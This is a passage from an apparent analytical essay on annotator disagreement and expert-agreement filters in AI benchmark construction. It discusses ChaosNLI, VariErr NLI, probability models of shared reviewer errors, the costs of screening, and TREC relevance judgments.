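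They also tested whether readers disagree because they have too little context. They made new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence, then showed people only the two words, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the changed sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, most people who saw only the words thought that "boating" might or might not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that picnicking was ruled out and others still considered it possible.

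Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people fall back on the same conventional meanings when they see little context, whereas a paragraph gives them more to interpret differently. They call this result exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring, and tired readers make more mistakes. Mistakes alone would spread the ratings out without forming separate clusters. The evidence for separate clusters was stronger for sentences than for single words, but no stronger for full paragraphs than for sentences.

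### A hundred labels per pair

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar dataset that also covers fiction, letters and telephone calls. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes 1,532 items from a related task about explaining events.

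Screening out careless workers by comparing them with the majority would have removed the disagreement the study was meant to measure. The study instead tested workers on separate items where more than 95% of 50 people had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and another 14% lost access later. The others eventually got about 92% of the test items right.

Nie and colleagues then had 100 different people label 200 of the pairs from each dataset. To compare two sets of labels, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If *p* and *q* are the shares of people choosing each label in the two sets, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the distance is

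d = √(½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ))

It is 0 if the shares are identical.

| | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 100 differed from the original label | 25% | 32% |
| Distance between the two panels of 100 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Distance from the first panel to the closest model | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Distance from the first panel to equal shares for all labels | 0.383 | 0.302 |
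| Both panels had the same majority label | 94% | 86% |

The two panels gave very similar answers. Two random samples from the same population would be about 0.04 apart on average for pairs that receive two labels, and about 0.06 for pairs that receive all three. The actual distances are close to these, so the splits are a stable property of the pairs, at least among crowd workers like these.

The majority label is less stable than the way annotators split, because a few votes decide the label when opinion is close to evenly divided. On 14% of the MNLI pairs in the sample, a second panel of 100 people produced a different majority label.

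### One pair that splits in half

One SNLI premise describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" at sunrise. The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so SNLI's label is entailment. In ChaosNLI, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

The original votes were also three to two for entailment on a pair about a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. This time, 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. Adding annotators resolved this dispute but not the one about the parachute, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the original five votes.

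The table shows how different rules would treat such pairs if people used only two labels and answered independently.

| Share choosing the more popular label | Two people match | Majority of five picks that label | All five match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 9% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 33% |
| 93% | 87% | 99.7% | 70% |

A filter that requires two annotators to agree has a 50% chance of keeping the parachute pair. If the pair is kept, its reference answer is equally likely to be entailment or neutral. A majority of five always produces a label, but a new group of five would choose the other label half the time. The label "entailment" looks the same in the dataset whether three or all five annotators chose it.

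*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) treats a pair as having a single correct label if at least 80 of 100 annotators choose it. Two annotators would disagree on 32% of the pairs that just meet this standard (the 80% row), so a filter that requires two annotators to agree would often drop them.

Five matching labels don't show that an item has only one reasonable label either. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 MNLI pairs with unanimous original labels to check whether workers were paying attention. At least ten new people labelled each pair and explained their choices. They disagreed on these pairs too, and gave legitimate reasons. Workers could choose several labels, and having to explain their answers may have prompted some to look for readings they would otherwise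 have missed, but the text did support those readings.

### Drop the pair or predict the split

On one view, the parachute pair has no single correct answer, so a benchmark shouldn't score it as if it did. The 2005 organisers acted on this view when they discarded disputed pairs. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists disagreement between annotators as a main cause of low-quality annotation.

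ChaosNLI provides good evidence for this position. Nie and colleagues tested language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and found that accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Most of the models' errors were therefore on pairs where the reference answer was close to arbitrary, and Nie and colleagues question whether it is useful to compare models on such pairs.

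On the disputed MNLI pairs, the best models matched the original labels 67% of the time. On the sample, the majority label from a new panel of 100 people matched them 66% of the time. When Nie and colleagues instead used the majority of the first 100 new labels as the reference, the best model scored 64% and the new panel scored 86%. A model could therefore equal or beat a large group of people on the original labels and still be much worse at predicting what most people think.

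The other position is that a model should predict the split itself. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that a language system should pass on its uncertainty about how people will read a sentence, so that the application using it can decide how to respond. This information would be useful in a program that drafts safety instructions, for example, if half the readers will take a sentence differently. Dropping the disputed pairs would remove the cases that test whether a model can predict disagreement, and could bias the benchmark towards simpler language.

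Under this approach, a model that assigns 50% each to entailment and neutral on the parachute pair has a distance of 0, which is a perfect score. A model that assigns 100% to entailment has a distance of 0.46, although it would get full marks under ordinary accuracy.

Predicting how annotators split has its own problems, because the split depends on who answers and includes their mistakes. A model can also do fairly well by hedging. On the MNLI pairs, giving each label a probability of one third matched people's answers slightly better than any of the models did. Researchers still use ChaosNLI in this way. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares models' predicted probabilities with the 100 human labels, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses the dataset in work on training language models with ambiguous labels.

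Both positions rule out the majority label for the parachute pair. Dropping the pair makes more sense if a benchmark is meant to test whether a model reasons correctly. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can anticipate how people will understand a sentence, it makes more sense to have the model predict the split.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Neither approach separates a legitimate reading from a mistake. If 20 out of 100 people choose an unusual label, they may have noticed a legitimate reading or misread the sentence.

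In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish legitimate variation, where annotators have valid reasons for their different labels, from error, where the reason for a label is invalid. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. In a second round, the same four judged whether each explanation supported its label, making 7,732 judgements.

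For the parachute pair, one annotator might write that a parachute brings people down safely, and another that the person could be paragliding for fun, with no danger to escape. Each could accept the other's reason and still prefer their own label. But an annotator who had overlooked the word "parachute" would probably reject their own explanation on rereading it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors. GPT-4 did best among the automatic methods but worse than people.

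The second round came two months after the first, and the annotators judged the explanations blind, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). This later paper uses the data to test a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators. The delay helps with this because a person who rejects their own earlier reason probably chose the label by mistake, while one who stands by it probably reads the sentence that way. The four annotators can still share a mistake and approve each other's reasons for it.

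### Expert tasks with computed answers

Expertise doesn't remove this kind of disagreement when the task is to choose a category. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme that experts designed to sort sentences in commercial documents by the reason they give for buying: performance, user experience and brand, or obligation and safety. The experts wanted one category per sentence, but they disagreed about which to choose.

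Rair and colleagues therefore used nine yes/no questions, three for each category. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, though the exact share depends on how many annotators must answer yes for a category to count. A sentence can promise both lower costs and easier compliance. Allowing several categories per sentence would fix the problem, while asking more experts to pick one would only measure how they choose between categories that both fit.

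Tasks with computed answers differ from natural language inference in a more basic way. On Manning's view, if 93 of 100 ordinary readers think a hypothesis is neutral, that is very strong evidence that it is, because the inference task is about what such readers infer. But if 93 of 100 annotators accepted BIRD's note and counted kindergarteners among pupils in grades 1 through 12, those 93 would be wrong, and the distribution of the 100 answers would be a poor target for a model.

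The permit task falls between these cases. A hundred analysts might show a stable split between the two counts, but naming the year in the question would end the split. Adding a similar detail to the parachute pair, such as a statement that the person was escaping danger, would make its label clear but remove the inference the pair tests.

Some expert tasks resemble the parachute pair. If a task is meant to test the choice of method, as with the stock-market hypotheses in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a benchmark builder could leave the method unspecified, record the range of results competent analysts get, and check whether the model's result falls within that range.

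Measuring that range well would take a lot of expert time. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, so 100 labels for one pair cost at most $5. In SpatialBench's second round, each expert had two days for about three tasks. At that rate, 100 attempts at a single task would take about 67 working days. With only two or three attempts per task, a benchmark builder can't estimate how expert answers would be distributed, but can ask the experts to explain their choices and judge each other's reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

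## What agreement does and does not show about a task

Benchmark builders rarely get more than three attempts or ratings per task, and they use them in very different ways.

| Benchmark | What the builders compared | Could people see the reference answer? | People per task, besides the writer | Rule for keeping a task | Later evidence of faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual entailment challenge, 2005 | Labels | No | 1 | Labels match and an organiser finds the pair uncontroversial | Teams that relabelled pairs disagreed with 4% to 9% |
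| GPQA Diamond | Choice of option | No | 2 experts | Both match, or one matches and the other made a clear mistake | Model scores suggest under 10% faulty, if answers haven't leaked |
| GAIA | Short answers | No | 2 | As for GPQA Diamond, plus some repaired questions | Users dispute at least 3 of 166 |
| VIALS | Short answers | Not at first | 1 or 2 | Answers match or experts reach a consensus | No known audit |
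| SpatialBench Verified | Computed answers | No | 1 or 2 | One expert passes | No known audit |
| BIRD | Query results | No, there wasn't one yet | 2 | Results match or experts settle the difference | 32% of Mini-Dev faulty in one audit, 53% in a later one |
| SWE-bench Verified | Ratings of fairness | Yes | 3 | No severe rating | At least 16% faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | Nothing | Yes | 1 | An engineer confirms that it is solvable | About 30% faulty |
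| Humanity's Last Exam | Nothing; reviewers scored each question | Yes | 1 to 3, then organisers | Models fail and reviewers approve | About 25% of text questions needed correcting |

Where reviewers could see the reference answer, audits found faults in roughly a sixth to a third of tasks. The entailment challenge and GPQA Diamond had people answer blind and dropped most tasks with mismatched answers, and they seem to have fewer faults. BIRD also had people work blind but kept the tasks on which they differed, and it has the highest fault rate. This suggests that blind solving helps most when mismatched tasks are dropped. However, shared errors probably explain more of BIRD's faults than its handling of mismatches does.

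The comparison is loose because nobody has audited all these benchmarks in the same way. Error rates from audits of BIRD alone range from 7% to 50% or more, as wide a range as in the whole table. The benchmarks also differ in ways that affect their error rates. A database query can go wrong in more places than a choice among four options, and Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models failed, which raises the share of questions with errors.

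Jin and colleagues, who audited BIRD, provide a comparison that avoids some of these problems, because they used almost the same method on Spider 2.0-Snow, another database benchmark. Its builders had corrected 45% of the tasks in a first round of validation and only 5% in a second, but the auditors still found faults in 76 of the 121 tasks with public reference queries, or 63%, compared with 53% for BIRD. In seven tasks, a model could pass only by removing quotation marks from the results, which the question didn't ask for. The 10-point gap between the benchmarks has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and Spider's queries are much longer, so the gap is weak evidence that BIRD's double-blind step helped. The drop from 45% to 5% is more informative, because it shows that reviewers can find few faults in a second round even when many remain.

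### How much two matches prove

A simple probability model shows what agreement can add. Call a task *sound* if its wording determines the graded result and its reference answer is correct. Suppose that 70% of a builder's draft tasks are sound, and that an expert reaches the reference answer with probability 0.8 on a sound task and 0.1 on an unsound one. These numbers are invented, although the 0.8 is in line with LatchBio's second round on SpatialBench, where experts passed eight of the ten control tasks.

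If two experts make their errors separately and both match the reference answer, the probability that the task is sound is

(0.7 × 0.8²) / (0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.1²) = 0.448 / 0.451 ≈ 99.3%

Each match is eight times as likely on a sound task as on an unsound one, so it multiplies the odds of soundness by eight. The odds start at 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. One match raises the probability to 94.9%, and a second raises it to 99.3%.

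Now suppose unsound tasks tend to mislead experts in the same way. If one expert matches a faulty reference answer, the next has a 70% chance of matching it too. The probability becomes

0.448 / (0.448 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.448 / 0.469 ≈ 95.5%

The second match now multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, which raises the probability by about half a percentage point. If the 70% figure rose above 80%, a second match would slightly lower the odds, because experts would agree on faulty answers more often than on correct ones.

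Requiring both experts to match also rejects 36% of sound tasks (1 − 0.8²). Even if the experts' errors are independent, a task with one match and one miss is 81% likely to be sound, so a builder who drops it will usually be rejecting a sound task.

The next table compares rules for up to three experts. The assumption for shared errors is that on one unsound task in seven, each expert reaches the faulty reference answer with probability 0.7, and that no expert reaches it on the rest. This gives the same 0.1 and 70% as before.

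| Rule | Sound tasks kept | Kept tasks that are sound, separate errors | Kept tasks that are sound, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert, who must match | 80% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| At least one of two | 96% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Both of two | 64% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| At least one of three | 99% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| All three | 51% | 99.9% | 96.1% |

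When experts make separate errors, a majority of three is an attractive compromise because it keeps 90% of the sound tasks and few unsound ones. When their errors are shared, 94% to 96% of the tasks kept are sound under every rule, and a stricter rule mainly discards more sound tasks.

The results also depend on the other inputs. These figures are for a filter that requires both of two experts to match.

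| Change to the inputs | Sound tasks rejected | Kept tasks that are sound, separate errors | Kept tasks that are sound, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Only 40% of drafts are sound | 36% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| Experts match on 50% of sound tasks | 75% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Experts match on 30% of unsound tasks | 36% | 94.3% | 87.7% |
| 40% of drafts are sound and experts match on 50% of those | 75% | 94.3% | 70.4% |

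The 30% in the fourth row is realistic, since GAIA's results suggested about 28%. The last row resembles a benchmark of very hard tasks, where writers make more mistakes and experts often fail. If errors are shared, agreement is least reliable on these tasks, although they are the ones where builders most need a check.

The model assumes that all sound tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. It also assumes that the builder removes any task with a mismatch, so it doesn't apply to tasks that a builder keeps after adjudication.

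### Estimating error rates without the right answers

A builder can't observe these inputs directly, because nobody knows in advance which tasks are sound. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a similar problem in patient records, where the true answer to a question about a patient may be unavailable. It gives a method for estimating each observer's error rates without that answer.

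The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the one most observers gave, and calculates how often each observer departs from those answers. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and recalculates the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

Two experts per task are too few to estimate the share of sound tasks. Even if all experts are equally able, the builder has three unknowns: the share of sound tasks, the chance of a match on a sound task, and the chance of a match on an unsound one. Two attempts per task give only two independent figures, the share of tasks with two matches and the share with one. Three attempts per task give three independent figures, as many as there are unknowns.

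The basic method also assumes that observers make errors independently, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose three experts attempt every task in the shared-error version of the model. All three match on 37.3% of tasks, two on 28.8%, one on 7.5% and none on 26.4%. A calculation that assumes independent errors can reproduce these shares exactly. But it estimates that 74% of the tasks are sound, when the true figure is 70%, and that experts almost never match on an unsound task. It therefore estimates that a task with two matches has an over 99.9% chance of being sound, when the true chance is 95.5%.

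The calculation is wrong because it counts most of the misleading tasks as sound. The experts' results alone can't correct this, because both explanations fit them equally well. The builder needs other evidence, such as a careful audit of some tasks on which all the experts agreed.

### Random and systematic errors

The coin-flip model of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describes a more favourable case, in which the number of disagreements is a fair indication of how many hard items the annotators agreed on by chance. Even then, if two annotators label 1,000 items, they can disagree on at most 33 if the builder is to have 95% confidence that at least 95% of the agreed items are easy. In their example with 100 disagreements, requiring a third annotator to agree as well would cut the possible share of hard items among the agreed ones from 13.8% to 7.7%.

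They also calculated how such items affect comparisons between systems. If 125 of 900 test items have coin-flip labels, luck on those items could make two equally good systems differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the set. This bound is cautious, and a normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8%. The coin flips don't favour either system, so the difference becomes a smaller share of the total as the test set grows.

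Systematic annotation errors can make a system look better than it is. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this using simulated data with known true labels. They added annotators' errors to the labels, trained a neural network on part of the flawed data, and scored it on the rest against both the flawed labels and the true ones.

When the simulated annotators' errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the flawed ones, because it had not learned the errors and the flawed labels marked some of its correct answers wrong. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so its score against the flawed labels could overstate its accuracy. This could happen even when kappa was above 0.8, a level many computational linguists treated as proof of good data.

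Most benchmark builders don't train the models they test on their own annotations, but a model can learn the annotators' habits elsewhere. One system tested on BIRD passed two tasks because it omitted DISTINCT where the annotators had also omitted it. Random faults in reference answers lower the scores of good systems, and systematic faults can also change which system ranks first.

An agreement coefficient doesn't separate these cases. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 tasks. They agree that 40 are sound and 20 are unsound, and disagree on the other 40. If each reviewer is stricter on 20 of those 40, kappa is 0.17. If one reviewer is stricter on 35 of them, kappa rises to 0.24, although the two agree no more often. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticise kappa for being higher when disagreement is systematic. Krippendorff's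 alpha is about 0.17 in both cases.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. A relationship suggests a pattern, such as one annotator regularly using label A where the other uses B. The test needs at least three labels, because with two, one annotator's label on a disputed item determines the other's. It also can't find shared errors, because the annotators agree on those items.

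### Reliability and validity

Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for researchers who label text, describes three forms of reliability. Stability means one person gets the same result when repeating the work. Replicability means different people working separately get the same result from the same instructions, and accuracy means results match a trusted standard. Stability in this sense is a weaker property than a stable solution procedure, because different people converge on a stable procedure.

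A reference answer is usually just the result of another person's work, so when an expert's answer matches it, the match is evidence of replicability. The match is evidence of accuracy only if the benchmark's builders have some other reason to trust the reference answer. GeneBench-Pro's builders have such a reason because they simulated the data and know the process that generated it.

Agreement alone does not establish validity. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for showing that labels capture the truth, since two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. A single benchmark task can also be sound even when two experts disagree on it, because one of them may have slipped. A mismatch on one task is therefore much weaker evidence of a flaw than low agreement across a whole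 set.

### Four claims about one task

Suppose two analysts separately count the building permits for 2023 and both get 1,204, the reference answer. Their agreement supports, to very different degrees, four claims that a benchmark builder might infer from it: that the wording is clear, that the answer is correct, that there is no other reasonable procedure, and that the task measures the intended skill.

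The analysts' agreement most strongly supports the claim that the question is clearly worded, because both had to pick a year column and picked the same one. But it shows only that the question is clear to people like them. If both work in the planning department, a budget analyst might still read "2023" as the fiscal year.

The analysts' agreement is moderate evidence that 1,204 is correct, depending on whether they could have made the same mistake. If the table lists renewals twice and neither analyst noticed, both are wrong. In the probability model, shared errors of this kind raised the percentage of kept tasks that were faulty from 0.7% to 4.5%.

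Agreement between two analysts is weak evidence that no other procedure is reasonable. If 30% of competent analysts would use the fiscal year and the rest would use the calendar year, two analysts would both choose the calendar year 49% of the time. The benchmark builder would need nine analysts for a 95% chance of seeing the fiscal-year method at least once, or 29 if only 10% of analysts would use it.

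Builders can allow for this by continuing to look for valid methods after release. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) describes SpatialBench-Long, a benchmark of longer analyses. Its builders had people reproduce the tasks independently and read models' attempts. They keep notes on those attempts because a stronger model may find a valid route that the grader doesn't accept. They also grade scientific conclusions instead of isolated numbers, so the exact route matters less.

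Agreement is almost no evidence that the task measures the intended skill, a property called *construct validity*. A model might get 1,204 by recalling a city press release, and the two analysts' work would not reveal that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students that bans calculators. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, even if mathematicians agree on every answer.

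Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They found that 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. A builder can test more directly whether a task measures a skill by trying to pass it without that skill. In SpatialBench's original quality control, Workman and colleagues told agents to look for shortcuts or rely on prior knowledge of biology, to check whether they could pass without analysing the data.

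### What makes annotators less independent

Annotators who work separately can still make the same errors. Krippendorff lists several practices that raise agreement without making results easier to reproduce elsewhere. They include choosing annotators who know each other well or have a stake in the outcome, giving them undocumented training, and letting them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus.

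Shared training is hard to avoid when a task needs specialists. Two biologists from the same laboratory may normalise data the same way without seeing it as a choice. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend annotators who are "common enough to be found elsewhere", so that someone else could repeat the work with similar people. A benchmark builder could recruit experts from different laboratories or professions. These experts would probably agree less often, but each match would be better evidence that the task has a stable solution procedure.

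Experts may also agree because they share written guidelines. Krippendorff's method requires every annotator to have the same written instructions, because it tests whether those instructions produce the same results. But a model that takes the benchmark usually sees only the task. Suppose the permit analysts' guide includes a rule to use calendar years unless told otherwise. Their agreement then shows only that the question is clear when read with the guide. The builder should either put that rule in the prompt or withhold the guide from the experts who test the task.

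Both experts may also use the same AI assistant. In the probability model with separate errors, suppose both experts copy the same assistant's answer on 30% of tasks, and the assistant is as accurate as they are. The share of drafts on which both match the reference answer rises from 45% to 49%, which makes the benchmark look better, but the share of kept tasks that are faulty also rises, from 0.7% to 2.3%. The effect would be worse if the task's writer had used the assistant too, because the experts would then copy any error it had put in the reference answer.

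Agreement statistics may not reveal such copying. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one annotator at a time with a language model, then tested whether Krippendorff's alpha stayed within a set margin of its original value. It did for film ratings. For judgements of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the test could not establish that the two values were equivalent, though this doesn't show that they differed. A builder therefore can't rely on agreement figures to expose a problem, and needs rules about assistants and a record of how people worked.

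### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can judge these threats only if a paper describes how its annotators worked. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect such details from 1,603 natural language processing papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks.

| Detail | Annotation tasks for which the paper reported it |
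| --- | --- |
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90% |
| Annotators' expertise | 87% |
| Number of items | 86% |
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work | 34% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24% |
| Annotators' training | 19% |

Papers usually describe who the annotators were, but much less often what they had learned or read before annotating. A reader needs that information to judge whether two annotators had separate reasons for giving the same answer. Reporting improved more slowly after about 2021, and a checklist that conferences introduced in 2022 made no clear difference.

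These rates are approximate. The language model matched the researchers' final labels on 80% of details in a test set, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers through words such as "annotator" in titles and abstracts, which may favour researchers who take annotation seriously. A project may also have provided training that its paper doesn't mention.

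The survey scores papers on up to 21 details, but these don't include whether annotators could see an existing answer, which is essential for judging an agreement filter. For such a filter, a benchmark paper should report:

- what each annotator could see and use, including the reference answer, guidelines, earlier attempts and AI assistants
- how the builder chose and trained the annotators, and whether they had worked with each other or with the task's writer
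- how many draft tasks there were, and on how many all, some or none of the annotators matched the reference answer at the first attempt
- how often annotators matched each other but not the reference answer
- the exact rule for keeping a task, and how many tasks the builder kept unchanged, repaired, settled by discussion or dropped
- whether someone new solved the repaired tasks
- what an audit of some of the agreed tasks found

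Counts from first attempts are more useful than a single coefficient. The VIALS paper omits them, but the GAIA paper reports them, so readers can estimate how many faulty questions got through. Publishing each annotator's answers or ratings, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, is even more useful because outsiders can then apply a different rule.

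## What strict screening costs, and cheaper ways to screen

Having experts solve each task independently is affordable when an attempt takes minutes. GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. In an essay on NYU's website, Rein roughly breaks down the cost of one question, with experts earning almost $100 an hour.

| Work on one question | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing it | 30 minutes | $50 |
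| Two expert attempts | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Three non-expert attempts | 60 minutes | $100 |
| Total | 2 hours | $200 |

At $200 a question, $120,000 pays for about 600 questions. Half went on the non-experts' attempts and a quarter on the experts'. A third expert would have added about $25 a question, or $15,000 in all. Finding one might have been harder than paying them, since Rein points out that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income.

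At the same rate, one attempt at a task that takes a day costs $800. Having one expert attempt each of 500 draft tasks would cost $400,000, and having three would cost $1.2 million. GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems would each take a specialist 20 to 40 hours, so two blind attempts at every problem would cost between about $500,000 and $1 million.

A builder who requires two experts to match the reference answer can save money by giving the second expert only the tasks that the first one matched. In the probability model from the previous section, where 70% of drafts are sound, the first expert matches the reference answer on 59% of them. The second would then attempt 295 of the 500 tasks, which lowers the total cost from $800,000 to $636,000. The builder still keeps about 225 tasks, now at about $2,800 each, but no longer learns when two experts agree with each other against the reference answer.

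### Four reviewers who must all approve

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict form of task review. Its 138 tasks, such as adding features one by one to a board game, are grouped into 32 scenarios that take an AI agent hours to complete. Twenty experts wrote the tasks and scoring rules. Four others checked that every task had an accurate description, suitable difficulty and a working setup. Tasks went back for revision until all four approved.

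If each reviewer approves a sound task 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four approve it with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the panel returns about 19% of sound tasks. At that rate, it would have returned about 26 of the 138 tasks even if all of them had been sound from the start.

The rule is good at stopping faulty tasks in a single round. If each reviewer misses 40% of them, as in the earlier example for SWE-bench Verified, all four miss the same one only 2.6% of the time. But a faulty task can come back unfixed, and if the reviewers judged it afresh each time, it would have a 12% chance of passing within five rounds. That chance would be lower if reviewers remembered their objections, and might be higher if they were eager to finish.

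Repeated revision can also put the solution in the prompt, because the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer who finds something unclear is to add a sentence. Suppose that, over three rounds, the builder of the permit task specifies that 2023 means the calendar year, names the column to use, and tells solvers to leave out duplicate renewals. Everyone now gets the same count, but only by following instructions. The task no longer tests whether an analyst would notice the duplicate renewals, which may have been what the builder wanted to know.

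Nobody has measured this effect for AgencyBench. The nearest evidence is from SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5 did much worse without the added requirements and function names. But those additions may have supplied only what a fair prompt needs. A builder could check by giving the final prompt to someone who knows the software but not the subject. If that person passes the task, the prompt probably contains the solution.

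Rein argues, also without data, that scraping questions from the internet or having models write them can make high agreement easy to reach but often sacrifices validity.

### What a strict filter removes

The most predictable effect of strict screening is a smaller benchmark. The 95% confidence interval around a score *p* on *n* tasks is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points with 500 tasks and 6.9 with 200. Cutting the benchmark from 500 tasks to 200 multiplies the margin by √(500 / 200), or about 1.58, at any score.

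Whether this is a good trade depends on which tasks the filter removes. Suppose 350 of the 500 tasks are sound and 150 are faulty. Two models score 60% and 50% on the sound tasks, and both score 10% on the faulty tasks. The last column assumes that the models' results on each task are independent.

| Tasks used | Gap between the models | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 | 7 points | 2.5 |
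| The 350 sound tasks | 10 points | 2.7 |
| 200 of the sound tasks | 10 points | 2.0 |

Removing only the faulty tasks makes it slightly easier to tell the two models apart, but a filter that also discards 150 sound tasks makes it harder than using no filter. This holds only if the faults affect both models equally, which the faults in BIRD do not.

A filter can also change which subjects a benchmark covers. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults. The table shows how the mix of subjects would change if a builder pooled these tasks and dropped those with a major fault.

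| Field | Tasks with a major fault | Share of the pool before | Share of the pool after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 42.2% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Medicine | 41.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Professional work | 38.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Coding | 14.1% | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% | 8.9% | 10.4% |

Medicine has about 950 more tasks than mathematics before the cut and about 300 fewer afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that mathematics tasks usually have numeric answers and simple graders. A builder who drops faulty tasks instead of repairing them may therefore end up with a larger share of questions with short answers. However, the agent looked for faults in the tasks and did not measure disagreement between experts, so a panel of experts might have removed different tasks.

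The evidence for a tilt towards textbook methods is weaker. The agent found major faults in none of 60 problems from the AIME school competition and in 34% of the 200 it checked from HARDMath2, a benchmark of graduate-level applied mathematics. That fits the idea, though writers also have more chances to make mistakes in harder problems. GAIA provides more direct evidence about difficulty, because people solved its questions and fewer of the harder ones proved valid.

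Strict screening may also remove tasks on which experts have good reason to disagree. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), two medical professionals reviewed suspicious questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some had options so similar that experts would have to debate best practice instead of picking a clearly correct answer. Dropping these questions is reasonable, because a multiple-choice test can't grade that debate fairly. But doctors face such choices at work, and a benchmark without them can't show how a model would handle them. To measure this loss, a benchmark builder would have to record which rejected tasks were badly worded and which divided experts for good reasons.

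### Document search, where rankings survived disagreement

Benchmark builders may not need strict agreement if they only want to rank systems. The best evidence for this comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by NIST, the US standards institute. Assessors judge which documents are relevant to a search topic, and systems score well if they rank those documents highly. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested how much the results depend on who judges relevance.

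According to NIST's slides on the experiment, 14 assessors judged documents for 50 topics, with three people on each topic. They often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that two people both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. If two people each choose 100 documents and have 60 in common, their overlap is 60 / 140, or 0.43. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) gives Voorhees's overlap figures as 0.30 to 0.49.

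Choosing one of the three assessors for each topic gives 3⁵⁰ possible sets of judgements. Voorhees ranked the systems using many such sets and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. NIST reports a mean of 0.938, so two sets of judgements typically order only about 3% of pairs of systems differently.

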